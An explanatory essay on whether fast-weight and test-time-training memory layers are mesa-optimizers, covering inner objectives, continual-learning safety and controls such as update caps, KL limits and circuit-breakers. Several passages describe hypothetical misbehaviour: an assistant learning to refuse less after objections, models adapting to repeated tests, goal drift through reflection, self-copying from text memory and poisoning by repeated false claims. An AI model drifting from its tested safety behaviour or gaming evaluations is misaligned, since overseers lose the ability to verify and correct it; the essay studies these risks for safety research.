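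Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, accept that sparse linear regression, and even an attention layer, might technically count as search, but they find this unhelpful for thinking about Transformers. They care about mesa-optimization that supports long-term plans with harmful results, and they treat it as a matter of degree. At the low end they place language models with long contexts that reason step by step. In the middle is a language model with a powerful memory that it can use to plan, and at the top is a system that simulates much of the world and searches over the simulations. A test-time training layer by itself would rank very low on this scale. Adding the layer to an agent could make the agent rank higher, because memory helps make longer plans possible.

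Hobbhahn and Peigné also doubt that networks will develop "clean" optimizers, which repeat one simple step. They expect messy heuristics instead, like those a chess grandmaster uses with one second to move, because repeating a step is an inefficient use of a feedforward network unless it has a special module for the repetition. Fast-weight layers are such modules, and Hobbhahn and Peigné say that their arguments would need rethinking if architectures became more recurrent.

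Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, reserves "optimizer" for algorithms that at least sometimes use foresight to choose actions, and adds a second category, the steered optimizer. People write its inner algorithm, which learns, models the world, plans and acts, and they never reset it. A separate system monitors the algorithm and sends signals, such as rewards, to steer it towards the right goals. He suggests that the human brain works roughly like this, with the neocortex as the learner and older regions doing the steering. Current test-time training layers aren't steered optimizers, since they neither plan nor act and they start afresh with each sequence. An agent that planned, learned from rewards and kept its fast weights between sessions would be much closer. Byrnes argues that a steered optimizer has an inner alignment problem of its own, because its programmers,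 though they know the code they wrote, don't know what goals it has formed since. If he is right, the fact that people wrote the inner algorithm offers little reassurance once the algorithm does more than store information.

Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, went further in a later forum comment, saying he would happily drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. His primary claim is that a trained system's intrinsic goals generally differ from the reward, however the system is best described. By that standard, neither a squared error in the code nor the name "memory module" settles whether any of these designs has such goals.

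## The case that the label matters less than unbounded, unreadable updates

A third view is that the danger of a learning model depends on how far it can move from the version its developers tested and whether anyone can read the change, regardless of whether it is called a mesa-optimizer. On this view, a system that everyone agrees to call a memory could be dangerous if its changes were large and unreadable, and a mesa-optimizer might not be if its changes were small and easy to read.

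The fullest statement of this case is *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series of LessWrong forum posts from Aether, a small AI safety research organization. In the third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Arike and colleagues (2026) call updates unbounded if an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that was extensively tested before release. Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, as with plain-text notes, and inscrutable if they can't, which is usually the case when the learning is stored in weights. Both properties come in degrees, and some weight changes may turn out to be interpretable. It also matters whether each copy of an agent has its own memory or all copies share one, since a bad update to a shared memory reaches every copy.

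Fast-weight designs differ in how much of the model can change during use. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, notes that Titans changes only its memory network, while the projections for keys and values, and the rules for writing and forgetting, stay fixed after pretraining. In Hope, almost all the parameters can change within a session. Testers therefore know that most of Titans will stay the same, but they can't assume this of Hope. Neither memory is readable, because both consist of weights.

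### The frozen-weights assumption

Knoche is mainly concerned with how much safety work assumes frozen weights. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, testers look for failures before release, and the results stay valid because the model doesn't change. Once the weights change in use, Knoche argues, guarantees can gradually stop holding and testers have no clear point at which to stop checking. He adds that safety training ties behaviors to the concepts a model has at the time. If later learning changes what the model treats as deception or harm, it may stop refusing a request because it now classifies the request differently.

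In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez (2026) imagines a coding assistant that updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose or are just annoyed. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it picks up that complying after an objection usually works out well. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

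In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk on evaluating models that change, Chan (2026) points out that fine-tuning on harmless data can already weaken safety training. She says the seriousness of the problem depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her thought experiments, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. A model that keeps learning may also adapt to the tests if they are run often.

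Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which might cope better with change. It checks whether a relation between answers still holds, so testers don't need a fixed list of correct answers. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, for example, but a self-driving car should still obey them the same way by day and by night. She also suggests classifiers that check a model while it is in use. She warns that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that they are probably not sufficient.

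The assumption is safer for today's fast-weight layers than the word "weights" suggests. W resets to W₀ at the start of every document, so the model as a whole is still a fixed function from documents to outputs. Testers can't try every long document, but the function they are testing doesn't change as long as W is reset for each one.

### Learning from data that nobody selected

During post-training, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behavior and add data meant to keep its model aligned. But a continual learner may do most of its learning after release, on whatever work people give it. Arike and colleagues compare this to another phase of training with a different objective, which is doing well at the job. Some jobs reward the wrong things. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. Arike and colleagues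 also cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

The effects of an update may also spread well beyond the task being learned. Nathan Labenz, a co-author of the paper that introduced emergent misalignment, described it when he interviewed Ali Behrouz on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code or give bad medical advice, and the models became malicious in general. Labenz's explanation is that training can strengthen a general tendency to give bad advice more easily than it can rewrite a large body of correct medical knowledge.

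How far this argument applies to a fast-weight layer depends on the inner loss. Arike and colleagues discuss agents that learn to do better at their work, usually from rewards or feedback. The memory in Titans only reduces its error in matching keys to values, and satisfying the user does not lower that error. The memory might still store an exchange in which a user objected and the model gave in, and the slow weights might then lead the model to give in again. An ordinary model can also repeat behavior from earlier in a long prompt. The additional risk comes from keeping W between sessions, or from an inner loss that depends on how well the agent's actions worked out.

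An agent could also change its own goals by thinking about them. Arike and colleagues expect some agents to notice conflicts between their values and resolve them by adopting a simpler principle, much as some people move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. Without memory, an agent would lose this conclusion when the chat ends, but a continual learner could save it. In a small survey, *Perspectives on continual learning*, eight of nine respondents expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant goal drift in the first such systems to transform the economy.

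Safety measures also lose what Arike and colleagues call the last-mover advantage. At present, safety training and testing come after nearly all of a model's learning. If learning continues after release, testers would need to examine a model with months of memories, and realistic memories would be hard to construct in advance. Developers sometimes remove dangerous information from pretraining data, but an agent could learn it later. A malicious user could also supply harmful examples one at a time, which are harder to spot than a whole dataset uploaded for fine-tuning.

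Bounded, readable updates reduce both problems. A bound limits how much a badly chosen task can change the agent and keeps the agent closer to the version that testers examined. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what it retained as well as what it saw. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post in the sequence, therefore recommends agents that keep memories in natural language, which people can edit or roll back. Barez likewise argues that an engineer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

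Storing memory as text has weaknesses too. An agent whose learned character is all stored in a few files could copy itself easily, and one survey respondent doubted that people could review so much text. Byrnes, whom the sequence quotes, argues that inventing new fields of knowledge would require changes to weights. If he is right, text may not be enough for the most valuable work, even though it is the safest kind of memory. Arike and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public, but they expect open-source versions to appear once continual learning is widespread. A large gap in capability would then put pressure on companies to follow.

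### What an explicit inner loop allows

The hopeful form of this view is that a fast-weight layer, although its memory is hard to read, is unusually easy to restrain. Its code states which weights change and when. An engineer can therefore cap the total change at some limit B with one extra line:

if ‖W − W₀‖ > B, replace W with W₀ + B (W − W₀)/‖W − W₀‖

The engineer can also log k, v and η for every write, reset W to W₀, or set η to zero. Setting η to zero stops the writes but leaves the rest of the model running.

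An optimizer hidden in activations has no separate component that an engineer could cap or switch off. In the Transformers that von Oswald's group trained on synthetic sequences, the implicit W was part of the same computation that produced the predictions, and no variable in the code set a write rate. An engineer would have to work out which activations encode W before logging its changes. Explicit designs have no advantage in resetting, however, because clearing the context erases whatever such a Transformer has learned from it.

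Several proposals include such controls. Barez suggests requiring models to stay within a measurable distance of their tested state, re-evaluating them if they go beyond it, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviors. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) suggests circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning when monitors can no longer predict where it is heading. It also recommends contractive update rules, which bring two different states closer together when both receive the same input.

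The delta rule with forgetting shows how contraction works. Suppose two copies of a memory read the same tokens, and D is the difference between their fast weights. If each key has length 1, one token changes D to

(1 − α) D (I − ηkkᵀ)

For η between 0 and 1, the last factor can't make D larger, so D shrinks by at least a fraction α at every token. With α = 0.01, any difference between the copies at least halves every 69 tokens. So a bad write fades, as long as later keys, values and gates don't depend on it. In a deep network they may depend on it, because a write in one layer affects the input to the layers above.

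Contraction also erases useful memories. A rule that reliably erases errors within a few hundred tokens also erases a colleague's name, unless the text repeats it. Training may also select against contraction, since the outer loop usually sets α, and in MesaNet some attention heads learned to forget almost nothing. To guarantee contraction, a designer would have to impose a minimum α and accept worse recall.

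Behrouz's answer relies more on what the model learns. When Labenz asked how to prevent alignment from drifting, Behrouz said he had no very concrete solution. He called continual learning "both an opportunity and a huge threat" for privacy and alignment. He said a model that keeps learning could adapt to a person's values, perhaps starting with human feedback and then moving what it has learned into slower, more persistent components. This would help preserve whatever values the model had learned, good or bad.

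Behrouz proposes filtering new knowledge during the transfer between fast and slow components. Someone who learns to paint from a bad teacher can practise, ask others and discover the mistake before the lesson becomes permanent, and he thinks a model should check new knowledge in a similar way. He also mentions a weaker defense that Titans already has. Noise produces a large surprise signal, but the learned write rate can keep it out of memory as irrelevant. Behrouz says such methods are not very effective against a severe attack. The filter is itself learned, so relying on it requires some confidence in what training taught it to ignore.

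Knoche expects that some companies might pay to maintain models that have learned their code, documents and working habits. Resetting such a model is the simplest control, but it would throw away that investment, so a company would probably hesitate to do it in response to a vague warning.

### A small change in weights can be a large change in behavior

With a cap on W, the layer's output for any query q can differ by at most B‖q‖ from what it would have been with W₀. But later layers can amplify that difference, and the model must either refuse or comply, so a small change in W can flip the decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever Wq is at least 1, and W is 1.02. Lowering W by 0.03 would make it comply with a borderline request where q = 1, though it would still refuse a blatant request where q = 2 even if W fell by half.

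The difference can then grow, because the model's answer influences what the user says next, and so what the model learns next. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where tiny errors in the starting conditions ruin a long-range forecast even though the equations are well understood. A learning system may also have several stable patterns of behavior, and tests that begin near one of them may never reveal the others. One pair of diverging runs would show that small differences can grow, but no number of runs without divergence can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue only that this is plausible, and call its severity an empirical question.

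One could limit behavior directly instead. *Angles of attack* suggests measuring how far the updated model's word probabilities diverge from those of the tested checkpoint, adding this up over a response, and returning to the checkpoint when the total passes a threshold. The usual measure is the KL divergence. Suppose a single word decides whether the model helps with a dangerous request, and the probability of helping has risen from 1% to 99%. The divergence at that word is

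0.99 log₂(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.99) ≈ 6.5 bits

A limit of 7 bits for the whole response would allow this change. A limit of 3 bits would prevent it, but would also prevent the model from learning a new colleague's name if that meant raising the name's probability from 1% to 99%. The two changes are the same size, and one is dangerous only because of its content.

Logs have a similar limitation. They record that the layer wrote v at k with a certain strength, but that helps little until someone can say what v and k represent.

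Knowing the bound is also not enough to predict what the rule will learn, which affects how quickly the memory reaches the bound. Consider 10,000 writes that each move W by 0.001. W typically ends up about 0.1 from where it started if the writes' directions are unrelated, because they largely cancel out, but it ends up 10 away if they all point the same way. A rule that keeps pushing in one direction can therefore reach a limit that a rule with unrelated writes would stay far below. Whatever they call the inner loop, anyone setting the limit needs to know what its updates tend to reduce.

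## Who sets the inner objective

Engineers specify part of the objective that a fast-weight memory's updates reduce, and outer-loop training sets the rest. The split varies by design, and it matters to whether these designs are mesa-optimizers because Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with objectives that programmers had not specified directly.

### The target in a test-time training layer

Sun and colleagues began with a simple task in which the memory f, with fast weights W, rebuilds a token x from a damaged copy of it. They then made the task itself learnable, because what they wanted in the end was good next-token prediction and they preferred not to guess which task would lead there. The resulting inner loss is

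ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

Here θ_K x is the key and θ_V x is the value. After the update, the layer outputs f(θ_Q x; W), where θ_Q x is the query. The outer loop learns all three θ matrices. Each setting of them defines a different reconstruction task, and Sun and colleagues describe the outer loop as selecting one of these tasks.

An example with single numbers shows that changing the matrices can change which W minimizes the loss, even though the line of code that defines the loss stays the same. Let x = 2, f(k; W) = Wk and θ_K = 1. If θ_V = 1, the target is 2 and the loss (2W − 2)² is lowest at W = 1. If θ_V = −1, the target is −2 and the loss is lowest at W = −1.

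The output also depends on θ_Q. If θ_V and θ_Q are both 1, the fitted memory outputs 1 × 2 = 2, and if both are −1, it outputs −1 × −2 = 2. The two layers have opposite targets but behave identically, so we can conclude little from θ_V without knowing how the layer reads its memory.

In a real layer, x is a long vector, and θ_V determines which parts of it the memory keeps. A simplified example is x = (2, 5), where the first number encodes a word's grammatical role and the second its topic. If θ_V = (1, 0), the target is 2 and the memory stores the grammatical role. If θ_V = (0, 1), the target is 5 and the memory stores the topic.

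Minimizing the inner loss ℓ alone would not produce a useful θ_V. The easiest solution would be θ_V = 0 and W = 0, which makes the loss zero on every token and stores nothing. Outer-loop training doesn't favor this solution, because an empty memory doesn't help predict the next token.

Engineers set part of the write rate, and the outer loop learns the rest. The rate is η = η_base σ(θ_lr · x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Engineers choose the ceiling, η_base, which is 1 when the memory is a matrix and 0.1 when it is a small two-layer network. The outer loop learns the vector θ_lr, which determines how far below the ceiling the rate is for each token.

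Some of the engineers' other choices had large effects. Sun and colleagues added components one at a time to a 125-million-parameter model. Perplexity fell by 1.70 when they computed gradients from a W updated every 16 tokens, instead of always from W₀, and by 1.22 when they added normalization and a bypass connection to f. Learning W₀ raised perplexity by 0.04, though the later versions could not train stably without a learned W₀. The projections were already learned in the baseline, so the comparison doesn't measure how much they contribute.

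### Learning the task outright

An earlier paper from the same group, on images, deals more directly with the choice of task. Researchers had already tried to improve models' performance on a main task by training them at test time on a self-supervised task, in which the answer comes from the input itself. An example is filling in a hidden part of a picture. Sun and colleagues call the two tasks "aligned" if improvement on the self-supervised task carries over to the main one. This is narrower than the usual meaning in AI safety, where alignment concerns whether a system's goals match what people want. Finding aligned tasks by hand had taken ingenuity and trial and error, so Sun and colleagues used the outer loop to find one.

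The network cuts an image into pieces and uses them as a small training set. A learned projection transforms each piece, an encoder with fast weights W processes the result, and a learned decoder tries to recover the original piece. The inner loop takes one or more gradient steps on the reconstruction error, with the write rate fixed at 1, and changes only W. The updated encoder then processes the pieces again through a second learned projection, and another branch of the network classifies the image. The outer loop compares this classification with the correct label and adjusts both projections, the decoder, the classifying branch and W₀, the starting value of W.

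In this design the reconstruction target is always the original piece, so engineers seem to have fixed the objective completely. But the decoder is learned, and it affects what the memory stores. Suppose the encoder is linear, W₀ = 0, and the decoder multiplies by the transpose of a matrix θ_V. The first gradient step on n pieces then gives

W₁ = (1/n) Σ (θ_V xᵢ)(θ_K xᵢ)ᵀ

The decoder's matrix appears where the value projection would, so the outer loop can determine what goes into memory even when the written target is the input itself.

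Sun and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. With 196 patches per image, a two-layer memory reached 74.6% accuracy, a linear memory 72.8%, and ordinary attention 76.5%. When they treated every pixel as a token, each image had 50,176 tokens, too many for ordinary attention to fit in computer memory. The two-layer memory reached 61.9% with one inner step and 65.2% with four steps that each used a quarter of the pixels, compared with 50.0% for the linear memory.

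So an outer loop can find a task that is useful to practise at test time. However, the comparisons are between kinds of memory and don't measure how much better a learned task is than a good handmade one. Sun and colleagues also note that their largely learned objective makes the inner loop "less interpretable but more practical" than in earlier work, where Transformers imitate regression on labelled examples.

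### Choosing the form of the loss

Both of these designs use squared error, which is itself a choice. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, give the technical account of MIRAS, the framework for designing memories. Its four choices fit together in one formula. At each token, the memory changes W to reduce

ℓ(W; k, v) + R(W, Wₜ₋₁)

The memory's structure determines what W is, and the inner loss ℓ is called the attentional bias. The retention term R controls forgetting by penalizing movement away from the previous state. The last choice is the algorithm that reduces the sum of ℓ and R. Titans uses gradient descent with momentum and learned gates. The outer loop learns the projections, as in test-time training layers.

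Behrouz and colleagues sorted existing sequence models by these choices and found that almost all of the models used either squared error or the dot product −vᵀWk as their inner loss. They then built three alternatives. YAAD uses the Huber loss, MONETA raises errors to a general power p, and MEMORA keeps squared error but makes its weights behave like a probability distribution.

The form of the loss can matter even when the keys and values stay the same. Suppose one key arrives five times, with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the memory finds the single number with the lowest total loss. Squared error gives the mean, 2.8. The Huber loss gives 1.5 if its threshold for a large error is 2. Cubing the absolute error (p = 3), which penalizes large errors more heavily, gives 4. An engineer who chooses between these losses decides how far one unusual token can move the memory.

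The outer loop may partly undo that decision by training earlier layers to produce fewer extreme values. It can also influence the objective's form if the designers don't fix all of it. In YAAD, for example, the Huber threshold varies from token to token. Behrouz and colleagues report that all three variants improved on Transformer and recurrent baselines, so squared error doesn't seem essential to this kind of memory.

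### Next-token prediction in both loops

One way to stop the outer loop from inventing a target is to give the inner loop the target that the outer loop already has. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, do this in a method called TTT-E2E. It has no separate memory layer with keys and values. A Transformer simply continues its normal training on the text it is reading, with the inner loss

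ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ), where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model with weights W gives to the actual next token

In the main experiments, the model works through a document in batches of about 1,000 tokens, as follows:

1. It predicts every token in the batch with its current weights. Its attention covers only the most recent 8,000 or so tokens, so anything older has to come from the weights.
2. It averages the next-token losses over the batch.
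3. It computes the gradient of this average with respect to some of its feedforward layers, those in the last quarter of the network.
4. It takes one gradient step on these layers and moves on to the next batch.

The attention layers, embeddings and normalization layers stay frozen because updating them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Each block that the inner loop updates also has a second feedforward layer that stays frozen to preserve knowledge from pretraining.

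The outer loop's main contribution to the update is W₀, the starting point. Tandon and colleagues compare two ways to train it, which for one update per token are:

ordinary training: minimize the average of ℓₜ(W₀)

end-to-end training: minimize the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Ordinary training optimizes a model's weights to predict well when they stay fixed, while end-to-end training optimizes the initial weights to predict well as they are updated after every token. In a small test with all attention removed, updating a normally trained model helped only slightly, but the model with end-to-end training predicted almost as well as a Transformer with full attention. Both attention-free models used next-token loss in the inner loop, so the right inner loss was not enough without an outer loop that prepared the weights for those updates.

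This preparation also affected the starting weights. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a full-attention Transformer even on the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only need to suit the text immediately ahead, because updates will adapt them to later text, while a normal model's weights must suit every part of a long document.

The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. Pretraining used contexts of 8,000 tokens, and fine-tuning then adapted versions of the model to lengths up to 128,000. TTT-E2E kept a steady advantage in loss over full attention as contexts grew, while two recurrent alternatives, Mamba 2 and gated DeltaNet, fell behind. It also processed a context of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Training was slower, though, taking 3.4 times as long at the shortest length.

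TTT-E2E was poor at exact recall. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the full-attention model retrieved it 99% of the time. TTT-E2E retrieved it 6% of the time, about the same as a model with the same limited attention and no updates. Storing an arbitrary string does little to reduce a loss that measures average prediction error. But a comparison model that stored keys and values retrieved the passkey only 1% of the time, so the choice of inner loss is probably not the whole explanation.

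Tandon and colleagues also converted a key-value memory into TTT-E2E step by step, using models with 760 million parameters. The loss was 2.827 without updates at test time, 2.818 with the key-value memory, and 2.819 with a simplified version that needed no separate query. Replacing the separate reconstruction losses in each layer with one next-token loss at the end of the network lowered it to 2.806, a larger drop than adding the memory had produced. All these differences are small, however, and come from contexts of only 8,000 tokens.

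### Next-token information inside a layer

Sending gradients back through a large part of the network for every update takes a lot of compute. Two 2026 methods keep a memory layer's local updates, which take little compute, but are designed to write information relevant to prediction.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* describes TTT-NTP, a method for adapting already released models. The method uses an existing feedforward matrix as W. The key is an activation inside that layer at position t, and the value is a learned projection of the layer's input at position t + 1, after the model has read the next token. Engineers therefore choose which position the target comes from, and outer-loop training sets the projection.

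One test on a 4-billion-parameter model varied only the target. With contexts of 16,000 tokens, the next-position target scored 82.4 on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts. Targets that blended several neighboring positions through a learned filter scored between 68.9 and 73.3. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, at least for retrieval. A learned filter gives the outer loop more freedom over the target than a projection of a single position does, but that freedom didn't lead to a better target.

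TTT-NTP uses a different inner loss after training. During training, the loss is the dot product −vᵀWk, whose updates are quick to compute in parallel. In use, the method solves a least-squares problem with a penalty on large changes, much like the one in the mesa-layer, and applies the solution before the model answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average RULER score from 55.8 to 59.7. Applying the training-time loss to the whole prompt in one step reduced the score to 12.6, apparently because frequently repeated keys dominated the update. The outer loop therefore never evaluated the update rule that the finished model uses. It trained W and the projection for one inner objective, and the engineers then substituted another with the same targets.

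In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026), Zhang, Ta and colleagues make the smallest change. Most fast-weight layers store a token's value under that token's own key, but their Falcon models store it under the previous token's key. If a text contains the name "Ms Ortega", the usual rule stores something about "Ms" under the key for "Ms". The shifted rule stores something about "Ortega" there, so the memory can supply the name when "Ms" next appears. Both rules can use squared error, but shifting the key by one position turns a reconstruction task into a prediction task.

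In Falcon, the slow weights produce the keys, values, queries, a forgetting penalty λ and a gain g between 0 and 2. The write rate is approximately g/(‖k‖² + λ). When λ = 0, an update multiplies the error on the current pair by 1 − g, so g = 0.5 halves the error, and g = 1.5 halves it and reverses its sign. The outer loop can set the gain anywhere in this range without making the current error larger. Zhang and colleagues report that the models they tested were competitive in language modeling and did better at adding numbers longer than those in training.

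Even with the shift, the inner loss differs from next-token loss because the value is a learned vector, not the token itself. Outer-loop training can also produce the pairing without anyone building it in, as it did in the Transformers that von Oswald's group trained on synthetic sequences.

### What is fixed and what is learned

The table compares the designs in this section for which all five parts are clear. "Learned" means that the outer loop sets the part.

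| Design | Form of loss | Target | Write rate | Starting weights | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model with two-layer memory | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: original piece, but with a learned decoder | Fixed: 1 | Learned | Fixed: gradient descent |
| Test-time training layers | Fixed: squared error | Learned: θ_V x | Learned, below a fixed ceiling | Learned | Fixed: gradient descent in small batches |
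| TTT-E2E | Fixed: next-token loss | Fixed: the actual next token | Fixed | Learned | Fixed: gradient descent in batches |
| TTT-NTP | Fixed: dot product in training, squared error in use | Learned: projection of the next position's state | Fixed | Learned | Fixed: added writes in training, exact solution in use |
| Falcon | Fixed: squared error or dot product, with a learned penalty | Learned: value of the next token | Learned, within fixed limits | Fixed: zero | Fixed: normalized gradient step |

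The form of the loss and the optimizer are fixed in every row, which supports the view of these layers as engineered memory. But most rows have a learned target, and this supports the literal view because the target determines what the memory will contain. Knowing only that a layer minimizes squared error reveals little about its objective, since the error is measured against that target.

### How much of the gap a shared loss removes

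TTT-E2E seems to remove the distinction between inner and outer objective. The inner loop reduces a loss on each batch, and the outer loop averages the same loss over the whole document. The target is the next word in the text rather than the output of a learned projection. A defender of the literal view would judge a candidate by whether training determined its objective, and by that standard TTT-E2E is a weaker candidate for a mesa-optimizer than a test-time training layer.

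But the two loops apply the loss to different tokens. The inner step reduces the loss on a batch that the model has already read, whereas the outer loss depends on how well the changed model predicts the next batch. Call these batches a and b. For a small step,

ℓ_b(W − η∇ℓ_a) ≈ ℓ_b(W) − η ∇ℓ_a · ∇ℓ_b

The update helps with b only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose both have length 1 and η = 0.1. The step lowers the loss on a by about 0.1. It also lowers the loss on b by about 0.1 if the gradients point in the same direction, but raises it by about 0.1 if they point in opposite directions. A long French quotation in an English article could cause such a conflict, because an update that improves predictions of the French may worsen predictions of the English that follows.

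End-to-end training reduces this conflict by choosing weights at which the gradients usually agree on the training texts. On a new text, the inner loop takes its step whether or not they agree, and TTT-E2E has no learned write rate that could reduce the step. The outer loop also has some influence through the frozen layers, which affect how an error in predicting a word changes W but not which word counts as correct.

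In TTT-E2E, the inner target is the next word, which comes from whoever wrote the text. If a web page repeats a false claim many times, the inner loss falls when the model predicts the claim again. The outer loop of a test-time training layer could in principle learn a θ_V that leaves such material out, but TTT-E2E trains on every token. Its inner objective is easier to understand than a learned one, but also easier for an outsider to influence. Tandon and colleagues suggest training on text that the model has filtered or rephrased, to protect it from spurious input much as gates do. The target would then depend on the model again, as it does in Hope, where the model generates its own values.

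When TTT-E2E writes at length, it already supplies its own training target, because it takes a gradient step on each full batch of tokens it generates, just as it would on a document. The outer loop trained on human-written documents, so it never scored updates on the model's own text. Tandon and colleagues tested this by having the model continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens. The continuations were more predictable under a separate language model than those from full attention, and the roughly 20 samples the researchers read seemed reasonable. They describe this evaluation as limited, and it used models without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

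Training after pretraining could separate the inner and outer losses again. A company that wants an assistant to refuse dangerous requests would normally train it on examples of good answers or on ratings, which then define the new outer objective. If the inner loop still minimizes next-token loss, a dangerous document in the context moves the weights towards predicting more text like it, whatever the ratings favored. Using one loss in both loops therefore narrows the gap considerably during pretraining, but the objectives match only as long as the developers want the finished model to do next-token prediction.

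## Whether the inner loop pursues the loss written for it

A loss written in the code doesn't prove that the trained model depends on lowering it. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested this on fast-weight layers whose inner loss trains a memory to turn keys into values. They reason that if such a layer stores and retrieves content, a lower inner loss means more accurate storage. Lowering the loss should then help the model and raising it should hurt, but neither happened in their experiments.

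### More steps, and steps in the wrong direction

The experiments used two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT updates its fast weights once per large block of tokens. It was run as a language model with 760 million parameters and as a smaller model for view synthesis, which draws a scene from a new camera position. ViTTT classifies images. In both designs, the memory f is a small neural network and the inner loss is the negative dot product −vᵀf(k).

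Liu and colleagues let trained LaCT models take more inner steps than they had taken in training. The inner loss fell, but text prediction and view synthesis both got steadily worse. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had not been trained for the extra steps, and Liu and colleagues themselves blame that mismatch. MesaNet got worse with fewer steps than in training, so a change in either direction seems to hurt. The dot product used in LaCT's inner loss is also a poor measure of accuracy. In a plain linear memory, a second step on the same token adds ηvkᵀ again, which lowers the loss only by giving the token more weight, just as doubling the write rate would.

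In the more striking test, Liu and colleagues retrained the models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that each update raised the inner loss. In another test, they read the memory with each token's key instead of its query.

| Version | Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis: image accuracy in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification: accuracy |
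|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

They report no repeat runs, so differences this small could be chance, but the reversal clearly did no serious damage.

Replacing queries with keys is a less informative test. Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence against retrieval, and add that queries and keys form separate clusters in a trained view-synthesis model. But reading the memory with the current token's key still returns whatever it stored earlier under similar keys, which is a kind of retrieval. Liu and colleagues also don't state whether they retrained the models for this test.

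### One update, written as attention

Liu and colleagues explain these results by rewriting the update. Let the memory be f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is its last layer and φ is everything before that. By the chain rule, the gradient of the inner loss with respect to W is the gradient at the memory's output, ∂ℓ/∂f, times φ(k)ᵀ. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

W₁ = W₀ + g φ(k)ᵀ, where g = −η ∂ℓ/∂f

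Reading the updated memory with a query q gives

W₁φ(q) = W₀φ(q) + g (φ(k)ᵀφ(q))

The last bracket is a single number that measures how well the query matches the key. So the output is a starting term plus a vector g, weighted by that match. Linear attention computes the same thing, with g as the value. After t tokens, the second term becomes a sum over all of them:

W₀φ(q) + Σ gᵢ (φ(kᵢ)ᵀφ(q))

If the inner loop also changes φ, the model passes each key and query through the current version of φ. Momentum changes only how much each gᵢ counts. The derivation requires a linear last layer without a bias term. Liu and colleagues apply it only to key-value losses, not to end-to-end designs such as TTT-E2E.

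If the layer is a form of attention, much of its optimizer should be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing parts of LaCT one after another. The language model did best, with a perplexity of 15.93, when the inner loop updated only the last layer. Perplexity then stayed between 15.97 and 16.31 as they removed weight normalization, the hidden layers, the token-dependent write rate and momentum. Only the last step had a large effect. Removing gradient orthogonalization, which evens out the strength of an update across directions, raised perplexity to 16.80. The resulting layer was ordinary linear attention with a learned starting matrix. It could process tokens in parallel, at 125 million a second compared with 4.3 million for the original layer.

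The reduced model is 0.87 worse than the best version and 0.37 worse than the original. The 0.87 gap, which Liu and colleagues call marginal, is more than three times the gap between DeltaNet and MesaNet in the comparison by von Oswald's group, though that comparison used different models and texts. The reduction barely hurt performance on images.

### Why a reversed sign can do no harm

For a linear memory, the dot-product loss −vᵀWk has the gradient −vkᵀ. Compare three updates:

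descent with value v: W + ηvkᵀ

ascent with value v: W − ηvkᵀ

descent with value −v: W − ηvkᵀ

With a dot-product loss, gradient ascent with value v gives the same update as gradient descent with −v. The slow weights compute the value as θ_V x, so the outer loop can cancel the reversal by learning −θ_V instead of θ_V, and retraining from scratch allowed it to do so. Ascent and descent should therefore perform equally well, whether or not the layer works as a memory.

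*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves a version of this symmetry that leaves the values unchanged and also covers memories with hidden layers. The proof reverses the signs of the last layer's starting weights and of the matrix through which the rest of the network reads the memory. Ascent from the new starting point then produces exactly the same outputs as descent from the original one. Hu also found that the ascent option in ViTTT's code reverses the updates to only one of the memory's two parts, so the image classifier was not a complete test.

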